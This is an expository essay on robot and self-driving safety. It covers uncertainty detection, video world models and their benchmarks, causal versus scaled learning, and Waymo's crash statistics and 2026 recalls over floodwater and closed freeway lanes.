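KnowNo, UNISafe and the failure detectors work without a causal graph. KnowNo's robots asked about ambiguous instructions, and UNISafe kept a Jenga tower standing, although nobody had written down what causes a microwave fire or makes a tower collapse. This is good evidence that a robot doesn't need an explicit causal model to detect its own uncertainty and act on it.

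UNISafe does need to predict the effects of the robot's actions, and its world model learned to do this from recorded actions. Gupta and colleagues would count such a model as causal if the recordings came from active interventions. If the recordings came from an operator who could see the tower better than the cameras could, they might contain a hidden common cause like the one in the braking log, where the driver saw a pedestrian that the camera missed.

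An ensemble would not reveal this problem, because networks trained on that log would all learn the same wrong collision rate. Their disagreement, which serves as the measure of ignorance, would be close to zero. Disagreement shows where data is scarce, but this error comes from how people collected the data.

Cannizzaro (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Causal artificial intelligence for robust robot reasoning under uncertainty*, builds structural causal models into the robot's reasoning and extends a method for planning under uncertainty to cases with hidden common causes. This addresses the kind of error that an ensemble misses. Someone still has to decide which variables the model should contain, so a robot with a causal graph would also hand over the boiling mug if the graph had no variable for temperature.

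It is harder to avoid causal reasoning when deciding what a robot should do after an alarm. Whether stopping would have helped in a particular attempt is a counterfactual question, which engineers can't answer from a failure detector's accuracy. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could answer it because they used a simulator, where they could return to the same moment and try a different action, as they couldn't on a real street. With one weakened VLA, the recovery routine made matters worse. In 51 of 87 failed attempts, there was a point from which the robot could still succeed by carrying on, but the routine worked from some point in only 41. Running the routine after a correct alarm would sometimes have turned a recoverable attempt into a failure.

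## Robot world models learned from video

Engineers usually have to program simulators like that of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues by hand, and these simulators often model towels, liquids and the flex in a robot's joints poorly. A world model learned from video could also replay a moment, but in scenes nobody has programmed. It takes an image of a real table and a list of movements, and generates a video of the predicted result. Its value for safety depends on whether the video matches what would really have happened.

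### From frames and movements to a predicted video

*GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) describes one such model, built by the robot maker AgiBot. During training, a separate network compresses a recorded video clip into a list of numbers, l. The training program mixes this list with random noise ε to get (1 − σ)l + σε, where σ sets the share of noise. The model receives this mixture, some earlier frames and the robot's movements during the clip, and learns to output ε − l.

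When the model is used, it has no recording of the future, so it starts from pure noise and removes its estimate of that difference in a few steps, leaving a prediction. It then keeps some of the predicted frames as memory and predicts the next stretch of video.

Other models predict only a compressed state, z_{t+1} = F(z_t, a_t), where a_t is the action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) points out, in discussing the video model Genie, that F samples from a learned distribution of possible futures and does not represent the physics of an environment.

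Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three uses for such predictions in their survey *Towards Safe World Models*. A planner can compare the predicted results of several movements and choose one. A policy, the network that controls the robot, can train on imagined attempts as if they were real. An evaluator can run a finished policy inside the model to estimate how well it would do on a real robot.

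Planning is especially sensitive to optimistic errors, because a planner searches for the actions with the best predicted outcomes. Suppose a robot considers 20 grasps, none of which would work, and the model has a 10% chance of wrongly predicting success for each one. If the errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one grasp looks successful, and the planner will pick a grasp that fails.

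### Arms that match and objects that do not

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models by giving each one the first image of a real recording and the exact movements that followed, then comparing the video it generated with the recording. The 335 recordings show human hands and two kinds of robot picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most are about two minutes long and include several attempts. In the human-operated recordings, about 40% of attempts fail, so a model that always predicts success scores badly.

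The overall score, out of 100, is the average of three others. One measures whether each attempt ends in the right physical state, using a vision-language model to check statements such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper". Another measures whether the arm and the objects are in the right places throughout, and the third compares their appearance. These are the results for AgiBot's G2 robot:

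| Model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full recording | Physical outcomes, full recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 42.06 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 38.31 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 37.97 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 33.43 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 60.26 |

Many of the errors concern the objects rather than the robot. Over the first 30 seconds, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but only 45.4 for the position of the object. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The gap appeared in every model tested, because the model receives the arm's movements as input and only has to draw them, but it has to predict the object's movement, which depends on contact, grip and weight.

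In one example, the model showed the gripper picking up a piece of fruit that the real gripper had missed. One model made the opposite error. It followed the arm well (80.8 for position) but showed a drawer still open that the real robot had closed, so it scored 0 for the outcome.

These models respond to actions, so they are "causal" in the loose sense. But a planner needs a prediction of what happens to the fruit, which an accurate video of the arm does not provide.

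A world model's predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go, because each one becomes part of the input for the next. If the model wrongly shows the gripper holding a fruit the robot failed to grasp, later frames will continue as if the robot had it. These errors therefore affect a planner that looks two seconds ahead less than an evaluator that simulates two minutes.

Using a vision-language model as the judge may be a weakness. Khose, Zhang and colleagues found that no single vision-language model reliably judged whether a robot in a generated video had completed its task, and that averaging several judges did not cancel their biases. Duan and colleagues ask narrower questions, and they checked their scores against the choices of 119 people who compared pairs of predictions with the real recording. The people agreed with the scores 88–93% of the time, depending on the measure.

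*WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark of 14 models, also found that high visual quality does not necessarily make a model useful for robot tasks. In another benchmark, *WorldOlympiad 2.0* (2026), a model called GR00T scored 0.903 out of 1 for matching the camera's path but came last for following the robot's path. Its videos kept the background intact even when the robot drifted off course.

### Why GE-Sim 2.0 holds up longer

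GE-Sim 2.0 attributes its model's stability to thousands of hours of recordings from real robots and to two changes in training. The first change deals directly with accumulating errors. In ordinary training, the memory frames are clean recordings, but in use they are the model's own slightly faulty output. Training on damaged memory frames therefore taught the model to continue from imperfect ones. The second change was to vary the time between frames, which lets a single prediction cover up to four times as long and leaves fewer steps in which errors can build up.

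Duan and colleagues suggest that another explanation is how the model receives the robot's movements. AgiBot's software draws the gripper's future position on each camera image as a circle, which is larger when the gripper is closer to the camera. Lines show the gripper's orientation, and shading shows how far it is open. The model also receives the position and direction of every camera, including those on the moving arms. With these inputs, it does not have to work out the geometry itself.

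All of these explanations are plausible, but, as Duan and colleagues say, the comparison cannot separate them because the models also differ in architecture, memory and pretraining. *GigaWorld-1*, another project on testing robot policies inside a video model, found that action encoding and memory design strongly affect how well results in the video model match those on real robots, which supports two of the explanations.

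Part of the lead probably comes from familiarity with the robot, because AgiBot had pretrained the model on its G1 robot, which resembles the G2. On a different robot, YAM, the model's lead over its closest rival in the first 30 seconds fell from 19.9 points to 6.8. Over full YAM recordings, Cosmos 3 predicted physical outcomes better than AgiBot's model, scoring 62.9 to 49.4. The benchmark team includes employees of both AgiBot and Nvidia, so the results on YAM, which neither company makes, are especially useful.

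GE-Sim 2.0 has no causal graph. Its engineers supplied the geometry of cameras and grippers, which they knew exactly, and had the model learn what happens when a gripper touches something. Many of its mistakes still involve contact.

### Physical laws or the nearest example

A model that has learned the laws of motion could predict situations unlike any in its training data, while one that only imitates similar videos could fail there without any sign of trouble. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested for this difference with simple two-dimensional videos of moving and colliding objects. The videos came from a simulator that followed known laws exactly, so the researchers could calculate the right answer for every case.

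Larger models and more data gave perfect results on cases like those in training and steady improvement on new combinations of familiar elements, but the models still failed on cases outside the training range. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitated the closest training example, matching by colour first, then size, speed and shape. A network trained on red balls and blue squares might therefore treat a blue ball as a square. A robot might similarly predict that a glass tumbler will bounce because it is the same colour as a plastic cup.

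Video models have improved since then. *Apple-π* (July 2026), a benchmark, finds that current models can capture the motion associated with a single law, such as gravity or momentum. They do worse when one law takes over from another, as when a sliding object falls off a table, because the speed and direction at the edge have to carry over into the fall. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws are the same. The improvement does not show that the newer models extrapolate, because their training videos are so varied that a falling object is hardly a new situation.

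Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about planets. They trained a network on simulated orbits, given as coordinates, until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it a little further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's laws from the orbits should have needed only those few examples to predict the forces correctly. Instead, its predictions fit a law that made no physical sense, and the law changed depending on which solar systems the researchers used.

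Their general test works the same way. The researchers invent many small data sets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world, and train the network on each. A network that has learned that state should make the same predictions for two inputs that share a state, and usually different predictions for two that don't. Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by where the pieces were. This grouping is enough to predict the next legal move but not to answer other questions about the board. The two mugs in the previous section posed the same problem.

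*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure with orbits occurred even with data sets as large as 20 billion tokens. It argues that a network's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern its design favours, influence which world model it learns. If so, more data of the same kind may not be enough.

These results do not contradict Richens and colleagues' proof that an agent must encode a world model if it can achieve many different goals. The orbit network had only one task and never acted. Similarly, a robot that only has to predict where a falling mug will land may not need to represent force, but it would need to if it had to judge whether the mug could injure someone's foot.

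### What "causal" adds

Adding causal structure is one possible remedy. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) does this in close to the strict sense, by adding a module between the part of a world model that compresses an image and the part that predicts the next state. The module passes the compressed variables through a learned causal graph, with a penalty during training that discourages loops. The researchers test the model with interventions, in which they change one variable in a simulator, such as an object's position, and rerun the simulation. The model has to pick out the resulting future from a set of candidates.

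In a simulation of three bodies attracting one another, the module raised the share of correct first choices from 11% to 41% for one type of network. It improved this score in 21 of the 32 combinations of network and simulated world, and worsened it in 10. It also sometimes made ordinary prediction worse. In a simulated chemistry task, one network's accuracy in predicting the next step fell from 99.5% to 16.0%.

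For a different network in the three-body world, most of the improvement did not come from the graph. The full method scored 31.0% on interventions, compared with 11.5% for the original network, but it still scored 27.7% when the researchers bypassed the causal module and kept the rest of their training procedure. During training, the method also relied on the simulator's true variables, which a robot's camera does not supply. Without them, accuracy on ordinary predictions fell from 91% to 9%.

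For each action a robot arm could take, the model in *WhatIf* (2026) builds an explicit graph of which objects would push on which, and how strongly. It infers the hidden facts of the current situation once and holds them fixed while it compares actions, as Pearl's definition of a counterfactual requires. This approach is closer to what a planner needs than a graph of three bodies in space.

*CSWAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal" only in the sense of causal attention, which hides future frames from the part of the network that selects actions. The system has no causal graph. It builds on FastWAM, a network that learns to predict both video and actions but generates only actions when it controls a robot. FastWAM takes a single moment as input and represents it in fine visual detail, so a new tablecloth can disrupt its performance. CSWAM adds a second network that processes several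 recent frames and represents movement and changes of state with less dependence on appearance.

Each version made 120 attempts to sort toys or fold towels with a real two-armed robot in unfamiliar surroundings. FastWAM succeeded in 27.5% of its attempts and CSWAM in 70.0%. In the hardest setting, where the room, lighting, table and objects were all new, CSWAM sorted the toys in 75% of attempts but folded the towel in only 10%.

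This is a large gain on real hardware. It also shows that past observations do not always hurt a network trained by imitation, although they did in the Grand Theft Auto experiment. But the result is evidence for better visual features and memory, and does not test whether causal graphs help. *CMC-WAM* (2026), whose title includes "causal mechanism coupling", reports a smaller gain over its baseline from unfamiliar starting positions, 66.7% against 61.7%. Its comparison of four candidate actions adds 390 milliseconds to each decision.

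### More data, including failures

Advocates of scale can answer that better data would remove most of the need for special designs. The experiments with CSWAM contain good evidence for this. The table shows success in a simulator whose scenes vary at random:

| Training | FastWAM | CSWAM |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 demonstrations in plain scenes | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| The same, after pretraining on 5,000 hours of robot data | 10.2% | 45.2% |
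| 2,500 in plain scenes and 25,000 in varied scenes | 91.8% | 94.3% |

When the training data included varied scenes, the older design did almost as well as the new one. Without varied scenes, neither design was reliable, and the choice of design made a large difference after pretraining. The last row does not test unfamiliar conditions, because the network had trained in scenes of the same kind. Someone also had to decide what the simulator should vary.

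*GE-Sim 2.0* says that robot learning is entering a "scaling era" and cites GEN-0, a robot model that Generalist AI introduced in 2025 and described as scaling with physical interaction. The GE-Sim 2.0 model has only two billion parameters but ranked first on the WorldArena leaderboard, ahead of much larger video generators. Its developers take this as a sign that varied robot data matters more than size alone, but they leave a systematic study of scaling for later.

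If errors fall predictably as data grows, engineers can measure them at several data set sizes, fit a curve and estimate how much more data they need. That amount may be very large. Suppose the failure rate is proportional to D^(−0.3), where D is the amount of data. Halving the failure rate then takes about ten times as much data, and cutting it from 10% to 0.1% takes nearly five million times as much. To reach the failure rates that safety engineers ask for, developers would need failures to fall faster than this as data grows, or they would need a different kind of data.

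Recordings of failures are one such kind. Suppose a grasp works 95% of the time when the gripper is within a centimetre of the fruit's centre and 10% of the time otherwise. A skilled operator is off-centre in only 2% of grasps, so 1,000 recordings contain about 20 off-centre grasps. The same number of recordings from a half-trained policy that is off-centre 40% of the time contains about 400. A world model trained only on the operator's recordings is likely to predict success even when the gripper is off-centre.

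AgiBot trained GE-Sim 2.0 on both successful and failed attempts, including attempts by robots running learned policies. Duan and colleagues also included failed or clumsy attempts in the training data for the G2, where they make up about 20% of each recording. Every model in the table of G2 results had trained on that data, so the comparison does not show how much the failures helped. Even with this data, the best model scored only about 60 for physical outcomes over full recordings.

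Policies can improve by training in a learned world model even when the model is imperfect, as *World Engine* found for cars. AgiBot's researchers ran a policy inside GE-Sim 2.0, kept the attempts that an automatic judge rated as successful, and added them to the policy's training data. The average success rate on three tasks with a real robot rose from 41.7% to 56.7%.

### Task success and harm

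Most of these experiments measure prediction accuracy or task completion, not safety. A task completion rate counts leaving a towel unfolded and pouring hot water over someone's hand as equal failures. The overall score in *WorldOracle* likewise gives no extra weight to cases where a model shows a failure as a success, although this error is usually more dangerous for a planner than the reverse.

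*The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring safety. The researchers catalogued faults in generated videos, such as traffic lights floating in the air, a car appearing from behind a truck, and a truck crossing a junction with an inconsistent sequence of signals. Automatic judges gave six video models average scores between 2.3 and 2.7 out of 4. The models scored lowest on consistency over time, at 1.8 to 2.2.

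The review also tested systems that control robots in simulation. Octo placed the right object on its target in 16% of familiar tasks and in none of the new ones. RoboGen broke the review's physical rules, which cover collisions such as a gripper hitting the table, in 5 of 11 tasks. Octo and a third system broke them at a rate of about 5%. RoboGen's high-level plans accounted for fragile objects, but the rewards it used to learn each movement depended only on an object's distance from its goal. A robot would therefore earn the same reward for putting a phone in the right place no matter how hard it put the phone down. These systems are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but a success rate still doesn't measure collisions or rough handling.

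A close match between simulated and real success rates can also be misleading, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. When AgiBot's researchers ran the same policy in GE-Sim 2.0 and on a real robot, the overall success rates were within one percentage point of each other. For individual attempts, however, the simulated and real outcomes matched only 81% of the time, compared with 63% for Ctrl-World. Suppose 50 of 100 real attempts succeed. If the model predicts failure for ten of those and success for ten of the attempts that fail, its overall success rate is still exactly right. Such a model may be good enough for choosing between two policies, but not for deciding whether a particular movement is safe.

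A planner could use methods like that of Mei and colleagues, which mark the parts of a predicted video that may be wrong, to decide when to discount an attempt that looks successful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues add that an evaluation is weaker evidence if the evaluator is not sufficiently independent of the system it tests. A policy and a world model trained on the same recordings may have the same gaps. For example, if the recordings don't include a wet cup slipping, the policy may grip the cup too loosely and the model may wrongly predict that the grip will hold.

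## Waymo's driverless fleet and the argument from scale

Developers can shrink the gaps in a system's recordings by recording far more of the world. Waymo, the self-driving subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has the longest driverless record in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles (436 million km) with nobody at the wheel. That makes its fleet the best available test of how much a driving system can improve through experience.

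### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known version of the argument from scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and programs that relied on massive search or learning overtook the hand-built ones as computers became cheaper. Sutton wants systems that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". The essay says developers should stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects and multiple agents, which make up nearly all of a causal model of traffic.

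The argument is strong for driving because a street produces more kinds of event than any team can list. A hand-written model will always leave something out, as Cruise's software left out a person under the car. A learned driver doesn't need a complete list, because the same training program can learn from whatever the next million miles contain. If good driving requires causal knowledge, the theorems of Richens and Everitt suggest that a network that copes with enough different conditions will have acquired it. Hand-built structure also fixes the categories the software uses to represent the world, and more data may not correct a poor choice of categories.

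Some companies have built their products on this view. In 2021, researchers at Wayve, a London company, proposed replacing the hand-engineered stages of earlier vehicles with "a recipe for driving with machine learning". Tesla's release notes for version 12 of FSD describe a single end-to-end network for city streets, "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code".

However, the tasks in Sutton's examples are safer to learn by trial and error than driving is. A chess program can lose a million practice games without hurting anyone, and its simulator is perfect because the rules of chess are known exactly.

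### Scaling laws for driving

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested part of the argument at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. Their networks receive a five-second history of road users' positions and speeds, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. They then predict how up to eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds, one small movement at a time, much as a language model predicts the next word. The training data came from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers.

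The researchers trained 84 networks, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, at seven computing budgets. For each budget C, they looked for the best balance between network size and the number of training examples. The best network size grew in proportion to C^0.63 (±0.08), and the best number of examples in proportion to C^0.44 (±0.06). With ten times the computing power, the best network would therefore be about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

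With the same amount of training compute, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so driving networks need far more data per parameter. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most recordings show uneventful driving, such as going straight.

Prediction error fell steadily as the computing budget C grew, following the formula L(C) = aC^b + L∞, where b is negative. The first term shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in computing, while L∞ is a floor that more computing does not lower. A curve with a floor fitted the results much better than one without.

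The meaning of the floor matters for the argument. If the floor is aleatoric, like which way a cyclist will turn in eight seconds' time, nothing will lower it. But Baniodeh and colleagues think the main reasons are more likely to be the limited data set, overlapping training examples and the basic information that the network receives. Better inputs could then lower the floor, while more recordings with the same inputs might not. The inputs they list have no entry for traffic cones, for instance. A network with these inputs could observe thousands of human drivers leaving a coned-off lane without receiving the reason, which is the problem of the unrecorded hazard again. (The study does not say that Waymo's cars use the same inputs.)

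The researchers also let the networks drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing power grew. This is good evidence for the advocates of scale, because several earlier studies had found that better prediction did not bring better driving. Baniodeh and colleagues attributed the difference to a cleaner comparison, in which they kept one simple design and changed only its scale.

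The researchers acknowledge that their budgets covered too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance. The failure count also approaches a floor. Because timid merges and collisions count equally, the total doesn't show which of them remain at that floor, and a safety engineer would want to know that.

They also found that ten miles of watching other road users from a Waymo car reduced prediction error about as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by a safety driver. Every car on the road could therefore be a cheap source of training data, though less informative per mile than a safety driver.

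### The safety record and its human benchmark

In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, adds that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists. The overall figures imply a human benchmark of about 1,026 injury crashes and an actual count of about 185. Chance alone could plausibly move that count by about 27 in either direction, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85%. This is too little to explain the reduction, so the dispute is about whether the benchmark is accurate.

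Nobody can observe how often human drivers would have crashed on Waymo's trips, so Waymo estimates it. The company starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates, leaves out vehicles unlike its own, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. To see how much the weighting matters, suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8. If that fleet has 2 crashes per million miles, its rate is 29% below the human average but 58% below the fair benchmark.

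Waymo also raises the human benchmark because people do not report every crash to the police. This correction is reasonable. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If Waymo applied that rate to the whole benchmark, removing the correction would lower the benchmark from 1,026 to about 700 and still leave a reduction of about 73%, down from 82%.

The choice of which human driver to compare Waymo with makes a larger difference. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If a sober, attentive driver in a modern car has half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo has 64% fewer than that driver. Weather also complicates the comparison, because Waymo can withdraw its cars when it turns dangerous, while people still drive home in it and their crashes count toward the human average.

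The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is unconvinced and points out that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception, and an average over many cities can hide a poor result in one of them.

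Even if we give these objections full weight, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers do on the same kinds of street.

### What the miles can show about deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker because deaths are rare. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million vehicle miles, which would mean about 3.3 deaths in 271 million miles. This national rate is a rough benchmark because it includes fast rural roads where Waymo does not operate. By the 3/m rule, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than the national rate.

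Waymo has passed that distance. By the end of 2025, at least two people had died in crashes involving its driverless cars, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In both crashes, another vehicle ran into a stopped or slowing Waymo. The injury figures include crashes regardless of fault, so a consistent comparison has to include these deaths too. If there were only two deaths, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, nearly twice the national average. A fleet with the national average death rate would have two deaths or fewer over this distance 37% of the time.

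How far Waymo still needs to drive depends on how safe its cars are. If Waymo reduces deaths by as much as it reduces injuries, about 400 million miles would give it an 80% chance of showing that its death rate is below the average. If it only halves deaths, it needs about 1.6 billion miles. Sifakis's target is about 4.5 billion miles without a failure, assuming the cars average 15 mph.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, which makes them a useful intermediate measure. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as quoted in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. But fatal crashes may have different causes from those that only injure, and one freeway collision with a road crew could raise the number of deaths considerably.

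### What is in the car

Waymo's system relies heavily on learning, but it combines several components with different jobs rather than using a single network trained on as much video as possible. In December 2025, the company described a large foundation model with two parts that process the car's surroundings. One combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. The other is a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a burning vehicle leaves enough room to pass, but the car should still go another way. A further network uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car. Waymo trains smaller networks to imitate the large ones and uses a small one to drive the car.

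Waymo's model passes information between its parts both as learned numbers and as explicit objects and lanes that engineers can inspect. A separate onboard validation layer, a kind of runtime monitor, then checks the proposed path and can use the explicit objects to do so. Waymo has not published enough to show which of the layer's checks are hand-written rules or how often the layer overrides the network.

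When a Waymo car cannot continue, it is meant to stop safely, and it has a second computer and backup brakes and steering in case the main ones fail. It can also send questions to remote staff, who give advice but do not steer. People at Waymo decide which roads and weather conditions the cars may operate in, and maintain detailed maps of those roads.

In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator for training and testing, based on Genie 3, a video world model from Google DeepMind. It generates matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or the weather. Waymo's examples included a tornado and a flooded suburban street. Realistic images of floodwater are useful for training a car to recognise it, but the robot experiments showed that a model can generate realistic images and still mispredict what happens on contact.

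None of these accounts mentions a structural causal model. The safety record is therefore good evidence that a car without one can injure fewer people than human drivers do, at least within a restricted operating domain. It is weaker evidence that scale alone is enough, because nobody has published what happens to the crash rate when Waymo removes the lidar, the maps, the validation layer, the remote staff or the weather limits. Some of the 82% must also come from advantages that have little to do with either theory, such as never driving drunk and sensing in all directions at once.

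Before the networks in the scaling study were trained, people had decided that a scene consists of road users, lane lines and traffic lights. The study shows that learning improves with scale when it starts from those variables, so even this study does not test Sutton's advice in its pure form.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

The events that led to most of Waymo's trouble in 2026 barely register in its injury statistics, because nobody was hurt in them.

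| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six separate events, cars pass ramp closure signs in Phoenix and enter construction zones |
| 20 April | An empty car drives into floodwater in San Antonio |
| 6 May | Waymo files a recall over flooded roads, covering 3,791 vehicles |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles over construction zones |
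| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways with updated software |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more cars enter closed lanes |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back freeway traffic |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo pauses driverless freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

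Electrek (2026) reported that the water in San Antonio swept the car into Salado Creek and that crews recovered it days later. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo described its remedy as interim. It had changed its maps and weather controls to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood, and was still developing a final fix. In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA asked Waymo for an amended report describing that fix.

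Waymo had already tried to fix the construction problem once. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), all affected cars had new software by 29 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, described freeway rides returning in late July. The incursions had resumed by October. On 5 November three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that Waymo's earlier corrections had not solved the problem and called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

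Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the new closed-lane recall appears to cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. In early December, Waymo was still working on the remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

The other November recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

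### Perception, causes, limits or rules?

The clearest case is the flood, where the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" but drove on at reduced speed, so the accident was not simply a failure of perception. The software seems to have represented some doubt, since it slowed down. Waymo says the defect is that the car may slow but not stop on faster roads.

Slowing down is a sensible response to most hazards because it gives the car more time and makes any impact gentler, but deep moving water can carry away a slow car as easily as a fast one. The system may have learned from ordinary driving that lower speed means lower risk, which is true in nearly all situations but not in this one. A causal model with variables for depth and current could have represented the difference. But it is equally possible that an engineer wrote a rule against stopping on a 40 mph road, for fear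 that another vehicle would hit the car from behind. Waymo has not said which explanation is correct, and the form's field for the cause is blank. Either way, a measure of uncertainty did not save the car, because the response it triggered was too weak.

Waymo attributes the closed-lane incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone and drove past closure signs. In the Bay Area, they may have detected the cones but treated the surrounding traffic as the greater danger. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the lanes were "kind of all merging" at the time, which would fit that explanation but does not prove it.

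A driving system that treats a closed lane as an escape route has misjudged what is likely to be in it. Human drivers almost never enter closed lanes, so recordings of their driving contain little about what happens when someone does. The error looks like a gap in causal knowledge, though better cone detection and a firm rule against crossing cones would also have kept the cars out.

The June remedy addressed several of these possibilities. It improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so even partial doubt now affects how it drives. Waymo also began to use information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. Because Waymo made all these changes together, one cannot tell from the remedy what the original fault was.

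The collision after an officer disappeared from view looks more like a failure of memory. The officer's instruction still applied while the officer was hidden, just as the child behind the parked van was still there. Again, the public account is too short to exclude a simpler explanation, such as a rule for proceeding after a certain time without a signal.

Waymo's December 2025 recall over school buses suggests that rules can also conflict. Cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on too early. The defect description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) refers to features designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, so a behaviour that engineers wanted in one situation may have caused the error in another.

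### Will more miles remove the failures?

Advocates of scale can read 2026 as a year of ordinary progress. The cars met rare situations, engineers collected the examples, and one update could change the behaviour of thousands of vehicles overnight, whereas a human driver who learns not to enter floodwater does not improve anyone else's driving. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and the June update may have worked fairly well. The filings list 13 incursions in April and May and 11 from October to early November, but Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for the two periods. If the cars drove three times as far in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than half.

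The opposing view is that each repair handles only the last arrangement of cones, and the cars keep encountering new ones. Problems with closed lanes recurred after a recall meant to fix them. NHTSA is now asking whether Waymo's fix for school buses worked, because most of the recorded violations happened after the company said it had installed it, Claims Journal reports.

The two views can both fit the early record. Suppose a fleet starts with 100 kinds of hidden failure, each of which appears once per 100 million miles on average, and engineers permanently fix each kind after it first appears. At the start, the fleet has one new failure per million miles. After 271 million miles, about 93% of the kinds are gone and the rate is about 0.07 per million miles. If the fleet instead starts with 100,000 kinds, each appearing once per 100 billion miles on average, the initial rate is the same,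 but after 271 million miles it is still 0.997.

The number of kinds depends on what the car learns from each example. If training on a closed ramp in Phoenix teaches it to avoid any lane that workers have closed, thousands of possible arrangements count as one kind, but if it learns only that ramp's pattern of signs, each arrangement is a separate kind. The lesson can be narrow, as it was for the CARLA driver that changed lanes for cones but not for a warning sign standing in the lane. Explicit causal structure might help most here, because a variable for "people may be working here" covers arrangements that nobody has recorded. It would help only if the perception system could set that variable correctly.

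Rare failures also cluster because the cars share the same driving software. Seven cars made the same kind of error on 18 May, and five events occurred in Phoenix on 19 April. Human drivers make different mistakes, but every car in the fleet may fail at the same closure until somebody intervenes. The usual statistics treat failures as independent, so they understate how bad a single night could be.

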